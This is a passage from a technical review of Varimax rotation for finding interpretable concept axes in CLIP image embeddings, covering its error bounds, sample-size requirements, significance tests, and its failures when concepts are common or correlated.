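The bound shrinks slowly: ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes about 18 times as much data. With n = 50,000 and Δ = n, the expression is about 52 times the loadings' standard deviation of 1. The theorem shows that the method works with enough data, but it gives no useful error bar for a real data set.

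The true error may be much smaller than this bound. *On varimax asymptotics in network models and spectral methods for dimensionality reduction* (Cape, 2024) studies random graphs in which hidden group memberships determine how likely any two nodes are to be linked. In a large graph, the error in any single node's rotated loadings is approximately Gaussian and shrinks like Δ^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as much data. Rohe and Zeng's bound for the same graphs shrinks more slowly, roughly like Δ^(−1/4), but it covers all the nodes at once, and Cape doesn't improve it.

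Cape also derives a formula for the covariance of the errors, which could supply error bars. In 100 simulated graphs with 5,000 nodes and four groups, the estimated covariance matrices differed from the formula by about 5% to 6% on average. But the proof covers only graphs of this kind, in which each node belongs to exactly one group, so applying the formula to image embeddings would require a new proof.

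### Do these theorems describe embeddings?

Rohe and Zeng's noise model fits embeddings poorly. CLIP gives the same image the same embedding every time, so there is no measurement error. The "noise" is whatever the k axes leave out, such as the other 462 dimensions when k is 50. If those dimensions contain further concepts, each one shifts many coordinates together, so the errors in different coordinates are not independent.

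The growth of d also matters because a loading combines all d coordinates of an input, and independent errors increasingly cancel as d grows. Adding images can improve the estimated directions, but it doesn't remove the noise in each image's embedding, because d stays at 512 for CLIP.

The CLIP model of Zhao and colleagues has no noise term. Rohe and Zeng observe that ICA results usually assume little or no noise, which allows d to be as small as k. In this respect, the CLIP setting is closer to ICA than to Rohe and Zeng's theorem.

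Bing, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, analyse a model between these extremes. It allows a fixed d and errors that are correlated across coordinates, although the errors must be independent of the loadings. The proofs assume Gaussian errors for convenience, but most of the results also hold for other errors with similarly light tails. For a variant of Varimax that finds one axis at a time, they bound the error in each axis by a constant times

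$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log n}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2 d\log n}{n}}+\varepsilon^2,$$

where ε² is the variance of the noise relative to that of the signal. The first two terms vanish as n grows with d fixed, but the last does not. Structure that the k axes omit could therefore leave a permanent error in the axes. Bing and colleagues can remove the last term if the noise has the same variance in every direction, which is unlikely for the omitted part of an embedding.

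### How many inputs do k axes need?

A rotation of k axes has k(k − 1)/2 angles, which suggests that the required number of inputs grows like k². Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that this estimate is nearly right even without noise.

They assume that all the loadings are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, zero third moment, variance one and excess kurtosis e > 0. The tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian, up to a constant scale. The analyst sees the loadings after an unknown rotation and finds the rotation with the highest sum of fourth powers. This rotation is close to the true one, with probability approaching one, if n exceeds a constant times the larger of

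$$\frac{k\log n}{e^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k^2(\log n)^2}{e}.$$

If n is below a constant times k², the best rotation stays far from the true one, with probability approaching one as k grows. For a fixed excess kurtosis, about k² inputs are therefore necessary and, up to logarithms, sufficient. (The last step of the printed proof of failure needs n to be below k²/(log n)², so there is a logarithmic gap on this side too.)

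The amount of data sufficient for recovery grows as e approaches zero, the Gaussian value. It grows like 1/e at first, and like 1/e² once e is below about 1/(k log n). Han and Zhang don't know whether this dependence on e is the best possible.

**Why too few inputs fail.** The proof constructs a rotation that fits a few rows too well:

1. Take the first k/2 inputs. Each has k loadings with variance one, so its squared length is about k.
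2. Point the first axis at the first input. Put the second axis in the plane of the first two inputs, at right angles to the first axis, and continue in this way.
3. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so most of these inputs lie largely along their own axes. A loading of nearly √k has a fourth power of nearly k², and together the k/2 inputs contribute an amount of order k³.
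4. The other inputs played no part in choosing these axes. Their loadings still have an average fourth power of at least 3, as Gaussian loadings would.

At the true axes, every loading has an average fourth power of 3 + e, so the sum of fourth powers over the n inputs exceeds the Gaussian value by enk. At the fitted axes, the excess is about a constant times k³. The fitted axes therefore give a larger sum than the true axes when n is less than a constant times k²/e, even though they describe only the k/2 inputs that determined them.

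Han and Zhang use a cautious constant of 0.005 for the contribution of the fitted inputs. For a rough but more realistic figure, remove the components along the earlier axes. The remaining squared lengths are about k, k − 1, and so on down to k/2, and their squares sum to about 0.29k³. The fitted axes therefore score higher than the true ones if the average excess kurtosis is below about 0.29k²/n.

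For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this gives:

| Axes, k | k² | k²(log n)² | Fitted axes win if average excess kurtosis is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 293,000 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.2 million | 0.06 |
| 512 | 262,144 | 31 million | 1.5 |

With 50 axes, the number of images is 20 times k². This is encouraging but doesn't guarantee recovery, because the theorem's constants are unknown and its logarithmic factor alone is 117. With all 512 axes, the number of images is only about a fifth of k². Very sparse concepts could still be recoverable, since an on/off concept in 5% of images has an excess kurtosis of 15. But the last column covers only one way of overfitting, and a more careful choice of axes could outscore the true ones even at higher kurtosis.

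Overfitting can also affect only some of the axes. Varimax can rotate a group of axes with nearly Gaussian loadings among themselves to fit a few images, while leaving the axes for sparse concepts in place. Keeping more axes than there are sparse concepts therefore adds axes that may be meaningless. An analyst can detect these by applying the rotation to held-out images, where axes fitted to a few images should lose most of their excess kurtosis.

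### Weak kurtosis in simulations

Pensky also ran the noise-free simulations with weaker kurtosis, drawing the loadings from t distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. With two factors, there is only one angle to find. The table shows the average error in Z over 1,000 runs, for loadings with variance one.

| Excess kurtosis | 100 rows | 300 rows | 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.171 | 0.098 | 0.077 |
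| 1 | 0.259 | 0.174 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.244 | 0.226 |
| 0.25 | 0.338 | 0.305 | 0.297 |

When the excess kurtosis is 6, using five times as many rows reduces the error by a factor of 2.2, close to the usual square root of five. When the excess kurtosis is only 0.25, the same increase in rows hardly reduces the error.

A random rotation would give an average error of about 0.39 after matching its axes to the true ones in order and sign, so Varimax does only slightly better than chance in the bottom row. An error of 0.297 corresponds to axes about 17 degrees from the true ones, and 0.077 to about 4 degrees.

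More data would eventually reduce the error in the bottom row too. For two such loadings, the average angular error is about 6.6/√n radians under a large-sample approximation. Reducing it to 0.077 radians would take roughly 7,000 rows, and with 50,000 rows the axes would typically be about 2 degrees off. Low kurtosis is therefore a serious problem in a study of a few hundred inputs, but a smaller one when fitting a few axes to a large image collection.

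Pensky also added independent Gaussian noise to the matrix in the case with excess kurtosis 6. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, the error fell from 0.36 with 100 rows to 0.17 with 500. The error at 500 rows was lower than in the noise-free case with excess kurtosis 0.25. But the matrix always had twice as many columns as rows, so the noise could cancel out more than it would in embeddings of fixed length.

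### A few extreme inputs

High kurtosis makes the axes easier to find when many inputs contribute to it. It helps much less when it comes from a handful of inputs, because the fourth powers give those inputs so much influence.

For example, suppose 50,000 images have 50 whitened loadings each. A typical image is then about 7 units from the origin, the square root of 50. Along an axis with Gaussian loadings, the fourth powers of the loadings add up to about 150,000. If an axis points straight at an image 20 units from the origin, that image alone contributes 160,000. An image less than three times as far from the origin as a typical one can therefore contribute more than all the others combined on that axis.

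Rohe and Zeng ran into this problem in a collection of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, represented by the words they contained. They computed 50 principal components and removed 12 that were each dominated by relatively few articles. They then applied Varimax to the first eight of the remaining 38, stopping at a gap in the singular values.

Kurtosis can't distinguish a rare concept from a few damaged or duplicated images. If five images out of 50,000 have a loading of 1 and the rest have 0, the excess kurtosis is nearly 10,000, whatever the five images have in common. An analyst therefore has to look at the images. Computing the share of an axis's sum of fourth powers that comes from its top ten images also helps. For an on/off concept in 5% of 50,000 images, this share is only 0.4%. If the share is close to 100%, the axis depends on ten images at most and may move or disappear without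 them.

### Does the program find the highest score?

Han and Zhang, like Rohe and Zeng, assume that the analyst has found the best rotation. With two axes, Kaiser's formula always gives it. With more axes, a program may stop at a local maximum, where every small rotation lowers the score but a large one would raise it. Bing and colleagues know of no algorithm that provably finds the best rotation for the full Varimax problem.

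Their alternative, deflation Varimax, finds the axes one at a time:

1. Use PCA to whiten the data.
2. Choose a starting direction and adjust it in small steps to increase the sum of fourth powers of the loadings on that single axis.
3. When the direction settles, repeat the search from a different start, until there are k directions.
4. Replace these directions with the nearest orthonormal set.

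Older deflation methods force each new axis to be orthogonal to the ones already found, so errors in the early axes carry over to the later ones. Bing and colleagues search for each axis without this constraint and make the axes orthogonal only at the end.

Searching for one axis is easier to analyse. Suppose that all the true loadings have variance one and the same excess kurtosis e, and let q_j be the weight of the search direction on true axis j. The expected fourth power is then

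$$3+e\sum_j q_j^4.$$

The expected fourth power is highest, at 3 + e, when the direction coincides with a true axis. A direction that mixes m true axes equally has an expected fourth power of 3 + e/m. The slope is zero there, so a search that starts at this point would not move, but it is not a peak because shifting weight towards any one of the mixed axes raises the expected fourth power. The expected fourth power for a single direction therefore has no false peaks, though a finite sample may create some.

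Bing and colleagues prove that the search finds a true axis if it starts close enough to that axis and clearly closer to it than to any other. The number of steps grows like log n, and the final error satisfies the bound given earlier. They also show that, when the noise is weak enough, no method can improve on this error rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

Good starting directions are harder to guarantee. For random starts, the proof requires n to be far above k⁵, which is 312.5 million when k is 50. The requirement rises to as much as k¹³ if the analyst wants a smaller chance of failure. Bing and colleagues also propose computing a start from the data's fourth moments. They draw many random matrices, use each one to weight these moments, and choose the one that makes a single direction stand out most. Without noise, this reduces the requirement to about k³ times a logarithm. When k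 is 50, k³ alone is 125,000, so even this guarantee doesn't clearly cover 50,000 images.

Random starts did much better in simulations than these worst-case conditions suggest. Bing and colleagues generated loadings that were zero 90% of the time and Gaussian otherwise, with 3 to 20 factors and at most 900 inputs. Random and moment-based starts gave similar errors, although the random ones took longer to converge. Trying several random starts did not noticeably improve accuracy over trying one. Ordinary Varimax was about as accurate as the deflation method, so local maxima were apparently not a serious problem in these data.

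Bing and colleagues compared deflation Varimax with ordinary Varimax on mixed images. They made 100 random combinations of two greyscale pictures and three images of Gaussian noise, then added more noise. Deflation Varimax recovered both pictures, while MATLAB's Varimax function recovered only one. They give no specific cause for this failure and don't compare the scores of the two rotations. A higher score for the deflation rotation would mean that MATLAB's search stopped too early, while a lower one would mean that the wrong axes score higher on the criterion itself. The settings may also matter, since row normalisation changes the criterion.

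An analyst can make this comparison by running Varimax from many random rotations, as Trendafilov and Gragn did with the box data, and keeping the result with the highest score. If most runs reach the same score and the same axes, a better rotation is less likely to exist, though still possible. If the scores are almost equal but some axes differ, the data hardly distinguish between those axes, so they are unreliable even in the run with the highest score. Restarts can't detect the overfitting that Han and Zhang describe, because every run uses the same images and may find the same overfitted rotation.

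## How can one tell whether the embeddings have preferred axes at all?

Varimax returns a best rotation even for pure noise, so an analyst needs separate evidence that the embeddings have preferred axes. Thurstone looked for such evidence in scatter plots, and Zhao and colleagues replaced this visual judgement with a hypothesis test.

### Looking for radial streaks

The analyst plots the columns of U against each other in pairs, with one point per image. A concept that is absent from most images and present to varying degrees in the rest produces a streak, because the images that show it lie in one direction from the centre at different distances. An on/off concept produces a clump instead. Before the rotation, streaks can run at any angle. After the Varimax rotation, the analyst plots the rotated columns in the same way, and the streaks should lie along the axes.

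In the citation data of Rohe and Zeng, Varimax aligned even the streaks of the last five components with the axes, but these factors were more diffuse than the first five, which suggests that they contain more noise. The space between the axes also shows which fields overlap. With k = 10, several journals ranked highly in both medicine and small-scale biology, and they filled part of the gap between those two streaks. The gaps between medicine and most other fields were nearly empty.

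Some axes have only one to three distant points instead of a streak. Rohe and Zeng call this pattern localisation and describe it as the biggest obstacle to using PCA with Varimax in practice.

Data processing can also create streaks. In the printed discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper, the psychologist Florian Pargent and two colleagues analysed personality questionnaires and smartphone sensor data. Filling in missing values and unsuitable processing together produced apparent streaks in uninterpretable components. Embeddings have no missing values, but black borders of different widths on photographs could create similar streaks in their embeddings.

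With 50 axes there are 1,225 pairs to plot, and anyone who looks at enough of the plots will find something that looks like a streak. It helps to compare them with plots of data that resemble the embeddings but have no preferred axes. The test by Zhao and colleagues generates such data.

### A test that rotates each row separately

The null hypothesis is that the rows of U come from a rotation-invariant distribution, one whose density satisfies f(x) = f(xR) for every rotation R. Under this hypothesis, a row of a given length is equally likely to point in any direction. Zhao and colleagues test it as follows:

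1. Compute the SVD of the scaled embeddings and drop the first column of U.
2. Compute a test statistic from the remaining columns.
3. Multiply each row by its own random rotation. The row keeps its length but points in a new, random direction.
4. Compute the statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of rotated copies whose statistic is at least as large as the original one.

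Rotating each row separately scatters the points of each streak in all directions, which destroys any preferred axes, whereas rotating all the rows together would only turn the streaks. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the rows are independent draws from a rotation-invariant distribution, the statistic has the same distribution for a rotated copy as for the original. A small p-value is therefore unlikely when the distribution has no preferred axes. The rows of U don't quite meet the condition of this proof, because U's columns are exactly orthonormal, while a rotated copy's columns are only approximately orthonormal. The difference should be small when n is much larger than k, and whitening each copy would remove it.

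One of the two statistics they use is the average absolute excess kurtosis of the columns returned by the SVD. It is quick to compute, but it depends on how far the SVD axes are from the streaks. If every column mixes 50 independent concepts equally, and each concept is present in 5% of images, the excess kurtosis of a column is only 0.3, compared with 15.1 for a single concept.

The other statistic is the highest Varimax score over all rotations, which can reveal streaks at any angle. For a fair comparison, the analyst has to repeat the Varimax search on every rotated copy, because the search can overfit both the original and the copies. The Varimax statistic responds to positive excess kurtosis, but the kurtosis statistic also responds to negative excess kurtosis because it uses absolute values.

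Zhao and colleagues also give a formula that avoids resampling when the null distribution is Gaussian, but it contains two errors. As printed, it subtracts about 3 from excess kurtoses, which already have 3 subtracted. It also uses 33/n as the variance of one column's kurtosis, but the correct large-sample value is 24/n. The wrong variance comes from a term in the proof that has n(n − 1) in place of n². A corrected formula would average the excess kurtoses with their signs and divide by the square root of 24/(nk). Their reported p-values come from resampling, so these errors don't affect them.

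### Why the test uses singular vectors

A raw embedding cloud with no streaks can still change under rotation if its variances are unequal. According to *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, CLIP's image and text embeddings lie on two separate ellipsoid shells, neither centred at the origin. This shape and offset alone would probably cause a test on the raw embeddings to reject the null hypothesis.

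Using U removes the differences in variance. Stretching a rotation-invariant cloud and then whitening it produces another rotation-invariant cloud. The null hypothesis for U therefore includes every centred distribution with elliptical contours, so unequal variances alone cannot explain a rejection.

### Results for CLIP

Zhao and colleagues applied the test to the ImageNet validation photographs and to two kinds of noise. For the first, they fed CLIP 10,000 images of 224 × 224 pixels with random Gaussian pixel values. For the second, they drew 10,000 random Gaussian vectors without using CLIP.

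| Data | p-value, kurtosis | p-value, Varimax |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of noise images | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Random vectors | 0.55 | 0.60 |

For the ImageNet photographs, both statistics were far outside the range of the rotated copies, which is strong evidence that the embeddings of real photographs have directional structure. Zhao and colleagues show this in histograms and don't report a p-value.

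Two large p-values on noise data can't establish that the method is valid, though the paper claims they do. A valid test gives a p-value below 0.05 for about one noise data set in 20, so checking validity requires many noise data sets. The noise samples were also a fifth the size of the ImageNet set, which made any weak structure in them harder to detect.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the noise tests with five random seeds and different values of k. For the random vectors, the p-values fluctuated around 0.5 without a pattern, as expected. For the noise images, they rose with k. Zhao and colleagues had expected this rise because extra columns add noise and make structure harder to detect, but that explanation requires the embeddings to have some structure. The trend may therefore point to weak structure in the leading components, perhaps from the way CLIP processes any image. It could also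 be chance, since the tests at different k share most of their columns.

The preprint is inconsistent about which CLIP model produced these results. The main text and the caption for the plots of p against k both specify ViT-L/14, and the caption lists 768 dimensions for the random vectors. The appendix describes the same experiments with ViT-B/32 and 512 dimensions, and the streak plots also come from ViT-B/32. The ImageNet result should therefore count as evidence about only one of the two models.

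The size of the departure matters as well as its significance, because even tiny departures are significant in a sample this large. Suppose each of 50 columns had an excess kurtosis of 0.02, which is too small to see on a scatter plot. With 50,000 images, the kurtosis statistic would typically be more than three standard deviations above its average for Gaussian data. An analyst should therefore report the statistic and its average over the rotated copies alongside the p-value.

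*Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions* (Betser, Levi and Gilboa) finds that a standard normal distribution approximates the statistics of whitened CLIP embeddings well. An exactly standard normal distribution would have no preferred axes, but the approximate result is compatible with the previous finding. Coordinates can look Gaussian on one set of axes even when the data have streaks along another, because each coordinate may combine many concepts. If 512 independent concepts, each present in 5% of images, were mixed equally, each coordinate would have an excess kurtosis of only 0.03.

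### High kurtosis without preferred axes

Leptokurtic coordinates don't prove that there are preferred axes. The multivariate t distribution is a counterexample. To draw from it, take a vector g of independent standard Gaussian variables and multiply the whole vector by one random positive number s:

$$x = s\,g.$$

Rotating x only rotates g, whose distribution doesn't change, so x has no preferred axes. But s is sometimes large, which gives every coordinate heavy tails. With ν > 4 degrees of freedom, the excess kurtosis is 6/(ν − 4) along every direction, which is 6 when ν = 5.

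The coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because a large s makes them all large together. Their scatter plot is a round cloud with some distant points in every direction. Independent t variables with the same kurtosis produce a scatter plot shaped like a plus sign.

Embeddings could behave like this if some kinds of image vary more than others. If half the images came from a Gaussian cloud and the other half from one twice as wide in every direction, every axis would have an excess kurtosis of 1.08. In a large sample, a test comparing this kurtosis with a Gaussian's would reject normality, even though no rotation would be better than any other.

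Keeping the row lengths solves this problem. For a row of length r in k dimensions, the sum of the fourth powers after a random rotation is on average

$$\frac{3r^4}{k+2}.$$

The table compares this with the original sum for two coordinates of variance one and five degrees of freedom.

| Distribution | Average of x⁴ + y⁴ | After separate random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent t variables | 18 | 15 |
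| Multivariate t | 18 | 18 |

The independent variables and the multivariate t have equal kurtosis on the original axes, but rotating the rows lowers it only for the independent variables. The rotated copies of the multivariate t keep its long rows and therefore its heavy tails, so the original statistic doesn't stand out from theirs.

The contrast grows with the number of dimensions. If k independent loadings have variance one and excess kurtosis e, each axis of the rotated copies has an excess kurtosis of about 3e/(k + 2). For 50 concepts, each present in 5% of images, rotation lowers the excess kurtosis from 15.1 to 0.9.

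### What can lead to a rejection

A single sparse concept can make the test reject. If one of 50 columns represents a concept present in 5% of 50,000 images and the other 49 are Gaussian, the average absolute excess kurtosis is about 0.3, compared with about 0.02 in the rotated copies. The test would reject decisively even though 49 of the 50 axes are arbitrary.

To find out which axes the data support, an analyst can apply the rotation to held-out images and compare each axis's excess kurtosis before and after rotating each row separately. With 50 axes, a few will have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so the threshold should be stricter. The same caution applies when an analyst tries several values of k or several rotation methods and reports the most favourable result. Mark Pilling raised this concern about p-hacking in the discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper.

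A rejection is also not evidence that the loadings are independent, which is the main assumption of the identification theorems. Under the null hypothesis, every direction is equally likely, and dependent loadings can violate this just as independent ones can. According to the blog post *Varimax*, analysts probably don't believe the model behind the method and don't need to, since they mostly use it for exploration. This is reasonable when they only want suggestions for what to look at, but to claim that an axis is the true direction of a concept, they need the assumptions or other evidence.

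A rejection doesn't make the axes meaningful either. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't handle structured noise, which would include the black borders in the earlier example. In the same discussion, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele argued that a factor's meaning always comes from outside the analysis. To interpret even the journal factors, a reader needed words from the titles and knowledge of the fields. Rohe and Zeng agreed that interpretation is a separate step, but added that data can still help once the analyst has decided what the categories are for.

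### Stability across samples and restarts

If the axes reflect the distribution of the data, a fresh sample should give nearly the same ones. An analyst can check this by splitting the images at random into two halves and running the whole procedure, including centring, scaling and SVD, on each half.

A suitable measure of agreement comes from research on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to write each embedding as a sum of a few learned directions. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on CLIP and three similar models. The Kempner Institute's page on the work defines the stability of two sets of directions as their average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one matching, which the Hungarian algorithm finds. For Varimax, the analyst should use absolute cosines, because the signs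 of the axes are arbitrary, and list the value for each axis as well as the average.

Even unrelated axes match to some extent. Two random sets of 50 perpendicular axes in the same 50-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of roughly 0.3 after the best matching. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. Some axes may also move because the two halves retain slightly different singular vectors near the cut-off at k.

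The Kempner Institute's measure compares separate training runs. The equivalent for Varimax is to restart the search on the same images. This is a weaker check than using new images, because every restart can overfit in the same way.

Agreement between the two halves isn't sufficient evidence of preferred axes either. Zhao and colleagues rotate UD when they extract concepts, so unequal variances could make their axes stable even without any streaks. Repeating the check with U rules this out, because whitened Gaussian data give unrelated axes in each half.

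## What goes wrong when concepts are common, occur together or exclude one another?

Varimax can return the wrong axes even when the embeddings clearly have preferred ones. The identification theorems assume that loadings are leptokurtic and independent. Common concepts can have loadings that aren't leptokurtic, and concepts that occur together or exclude one another have dependent loadings. More data doesn't correct the resulting errors, because the expected score is highest at the wrong rotation.

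### Common concepts

Suppose 30% of photographs show grass and 30% show a person, independently. An on/off loading has positive excess kurtosis only if its concept appears in fewer than about 21% or more than about 79% of inputs. Here, each loading has an excess kurtosis of about −1.24. After whitening, the expected Varimax score is 1.52 at the true axes and 2.76 at 45 degrees from them, so Varimax returns the wrong axes.

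One of these axes is the sum of the two loadings, and its top images are the 9% that show a person on grass. The other axis is the difference between the loadings, with grass without people at one end and people without grass at the other, each making up 21% of the images. An analyst could easily name both axes without suspecting a mistake.

The four combinations of the two concepts form the corners of a square whose sides lie along the concept directions. If both concepts are rare, the mean is close to the "neither" corner, and the two sides that meet there look like streaks. As the concepts become more common, the mean moves towards the middle of the square. From there, the corners lie along the diagonals, so Varimax puts its axes along the diagonals too.

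A single common concept does little harm among rare ones, because Varimax on whitened loadings only needs the excess kurtoses of every pair of concepts to have a positive sum. For example, if grass is present 30% of the time and butterflies 10%, their excess kurtoses sum to about 3.9. When two concepts are common, their axes mix with each other, but the axes of the rare concepts can stay in place.

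Concepts for broad categories are likely to be common. In the printed discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper, Yang Liu gave the example of a bifactor structure, where each row has two non-zero loadings. A photograph of a poodle might load on a general animal factor and on a narrower poodle factor. Liu pointed out that such data don't meet the five-sixths sparsity condition if there are fewer than 12 factors. A factor that is non-zero in every row can't meet the condition, but it may still be leptokurtic if its distribution has a long tail.

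### Criteria that work for common concepts

The simplest remedy is to use FastICA's criterion, the sum of squared excess kurtoses. For grass and people, this sum is 3.07 at the true axes and 0.77 at 45 degrees from them. The criterion still fails when several concepts each appear in 21.1% of images.

Skewness can fill this gap. It is the third central moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and for an on/off loading it is zero only when the loading is on 50% of the time.

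| Share of inputs with the concept | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.13 | 15.1 |
| 21.1% | 1.41 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.87 | −1.24 |
| 50% | 0 | −2 |

A standard approximation in ICA combines the two. For a variable with variance one, skewness γ and excess kurtosis e, it measures the distance from a Gaussian by

$$J \approx \frac{\gamma^2}{12}+\frac{e^2}{48}.$$

The sum of J over the axes is highest at the true axes if the whitened loadings are independent. To see why, let O be the leftover rotation. The skewness on axis l is then Σ_j O_jl³γ_j. The squares O_jl² are weights that sum to one, so Jensen's inequality gives

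$$\Big(\sum_j O_{jl}^3\gamma_j\Big)^2 \le \sum_j O_{jl}^4\gamma_j^2 \le \sum_j O_{jl}^2\gamma_j^2.$$

The sum over the axes is at most Σ_j γ_j², the value at the true axes. The same argument works for the squared kurtoses. An on/off loading never has zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis at once, so for independent on/off concepts only signed permutations reach the maximum, however often each concept occurs.

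In the same discussion, Kaizheng Wang cites 1997 work by Aapo Hyvärinen that found advantages over kurtosis in several other measures of non-Gaussianity. Wang adds that choosing one for modern statistical models needs more research.

**L1 rotation** minimises the sum of the absolute loadings. Chen and Xu (2023), in *Discussion*, compared it with Varimax on simulated matrices with five factors and either 100 or 200 rows and columns. In their sparse setting, each loading was zero with probability one half and Gaussian otherwise. In their dense setting, the loadings followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails but produces no exact zeros. Over 100 simulations, L1 rotation had lower errors in the sparse setting and Varimax had lower errors in the dense one.

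The sparse result makes sense because L1 rotation is very sensitive to zeros. Turning the axes by a small angle θ changes a zero loading to about θ times another loading. This raises the sum of absolute values in proportion to θ, while the expected sum of fourth powers falls only in proportion to θ². The dense data have no zeros, so L1 rotation doesn't have this advantage there.

However, the simulation doesn't test the failure described above. The loadings in both settings are leptokurtic, with excess kurtoses of 3 and 6, so Varimax would find the right axes with enough data. The sparse setting also shows that a concept can be present in half the inputs without causing a problem if its strength varies enough.

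For on/off concepts, L1 rotation helps only if the analyst knows which loading means "absent". In the grass and people example, suppose the directions are orthogonal and equally long, and loadings are measured from the point where neither concept is present. The average sum of absolute loadings is then 0.60 at the true axes and 0.72 at 45 degrees, so L1 rotation, which minimises this sum, chooses the true axes. After centring, the values are 0.84 and 0.71, so it wrongly chooses the 45-degree axes, as Varimax does. The average embedding of a real network may include an offset unrelated to the concepts, so the right zero point is usually unknown.

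### Concepts that occur together

Photographs of butterflies often show flowers, so the butterfly and flower loadings are positively correlated. Whitening removes this correlation and no rotation can restore it, so Varimax on U can't recover the true loadings, even with unlimited data.

Varimax can still come close if the correlation ρ between two concepts is small. In the best case, each axis misses its concept by an angle of ½ arcsin ρ in the whitened space, and the cosine of this angle is the correlation between a returned loading and the true one. With ρ = 0.5, the angle is 15 degrees and the correlation between the loadings is 0.97.

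Varimax may not choose these best axes, because images with both concepts form a streak of their own. Suppose that butterflies and flowers are rare, equally common on/off concepts with orthogonal directions of equal length, and that Varimax rotates UD. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the sum of fourth powers as follows:

- An image with one concept has loadings (1, 0), which become (0.71, −0.71). Its contribution falls from 1 to ½.
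- An image with both has loadings (1, 1), which become (1.41, 0). Its contribution rises from 2 to 4.

Varimax rotates away from the concept axes when more than a third of the butterfly photographs include flowers. The same calculation for U gives a limit of one half, because whitening shortens the streak of images with both concepts. For L1 rotation on UD, with coordinates measured from the point where neither concept is present, the limit is about 59%.

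Past the limit, one axis stands for butterflies on flowers, and the other contrasts butterflies alone with flowers alone. The first axis would look easy to interpret. The butterfly axis that Zhao and colleagues display has butterflies feeding on flowers among its top images, so it could be an axis for butterflies or for the combination. Scoring photographs of butterflies without flowers on that axis would help tell which.

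A correlation can also have more than one legitimate description. In Liu's example, two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.25, and each affects three of six variables. Three uncorrelated factors produce exactly the same distribution. One affects all six variables with weight 0.5, and each of the others affects three with weight 0.87. Similarly, snow and skiing could be two correlated concepts, or they could share a general concept of winter. Liu argued that both explanations can be meaningful, which is a reason not to equate a "scientifically meaningful category" with an identifiable factor.

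### Using the encoder's gradients

Leemann and colleagues look for correlated concepts with a method that doesn't depend on how the loadings are distributed. In their setup, an image generator g turns concept values z into pixels, and an encoder f turns the pixels into an embedding. If the embedding is Dz for some invertible matrix D, the task is to find a matrix M that inverts D, up to the order and scale of the concepts.

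The first method, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), assumes that small changes in different concepts affect different pixels. For example, one concept might change the color of a bird's wings and another the color of its legs. The pixels each concept affects may vary from image to image. The second method, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), allows several concepts to affect the same pixels. It requires only that the patterns of pixel changes for different concepts are at right angles to each other.

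Both methods also need what Leemann and colleagues call a faithful encoder. Its embedding must preserve all the concept values linearly, and must not change under any small pixel change that no change in the concepts could produce. Under these conditions, the encoder's gradients with respect to the pixels show which concept controls which pixels.

DMA then searches for directions whose gradients don't overlap. If a direction mixes wing color with leg color, its gradient covers both regions. Since M is invertible, at least one other direction must also respond to the wings or the legs, so the two gradients overlap. Only directions that each follow a single concept avoid this overlap. In practice, according to Leemann and colleagues' supplement, the algorithm takes the absolute values of the gradients, scales each direction's gradient to length one, and adjusts M by gradient descent to reduce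 the overlap.

For IMA, orthogonal gradients alone don't determine the concepts. If one concept controls the left half of the sky and another the right half, concepts that control the upper and lower halves might also have orthogonal gradients. Identifying the concepts therefore also requires two images between which the size of each concept's gradient changes by a different ratio. These unequal ratios determine the concepts in the same way that unequal variances determine the principal components in PCA.

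Experiments on two artificial datasets confirmed the theory. Images of four bars with disjoint pixels satisfied the assumptions of DMA but not the ratio condition of IMA, and only DMA recovered the concepts. Images of a single bar that varied in color, width and position satisfied the ratio condition of IMA but not the assumptions of DMA, and only IMA recovered the concepts.

Leemann and colleagues then trained networks on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images with six known factors, such as floor color and object size. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how closely its directions matched the factors one to one. The experiment most relevant to Varimax used a classifier with a six-dimensional embedding. They correlated floor color with background color by limiting s, the typical difference between the two values on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows average scores over five training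 runs.

| Correlation | Original axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| s = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| s = 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| s = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Without the correlation, ICA scored far higher than the other methods. At s = 0.2 its score had fallen by half, to below PCA's. It partly recovered at s = 0.1, perhaps because two almost identical factors begin to act as one, which leaves a set of nearly independent factors. DMA scored highest in all three correlated cases, but still well below the 0.65 that ICA reached on independent factors.

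Another experiment used autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress and reconstruct images. The autoencoders were trained with four methods designed to put each factor on its own axis. Each method was tested with three different pairs of correlated factors, and DMA scored highest in 11 of the 12 cases. PCA scored lower than the original axes in all 12, and ICA scored higher than them in only two. This is a hard test for any later rotation, because the training methods already favored the original axes.

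Leemann and colleagues recommend ICA only when there is evidence that the concepts are independent. They didn't test Varimax, but it also relies on independence, so it probably has the same weakness, though its scores could differ.

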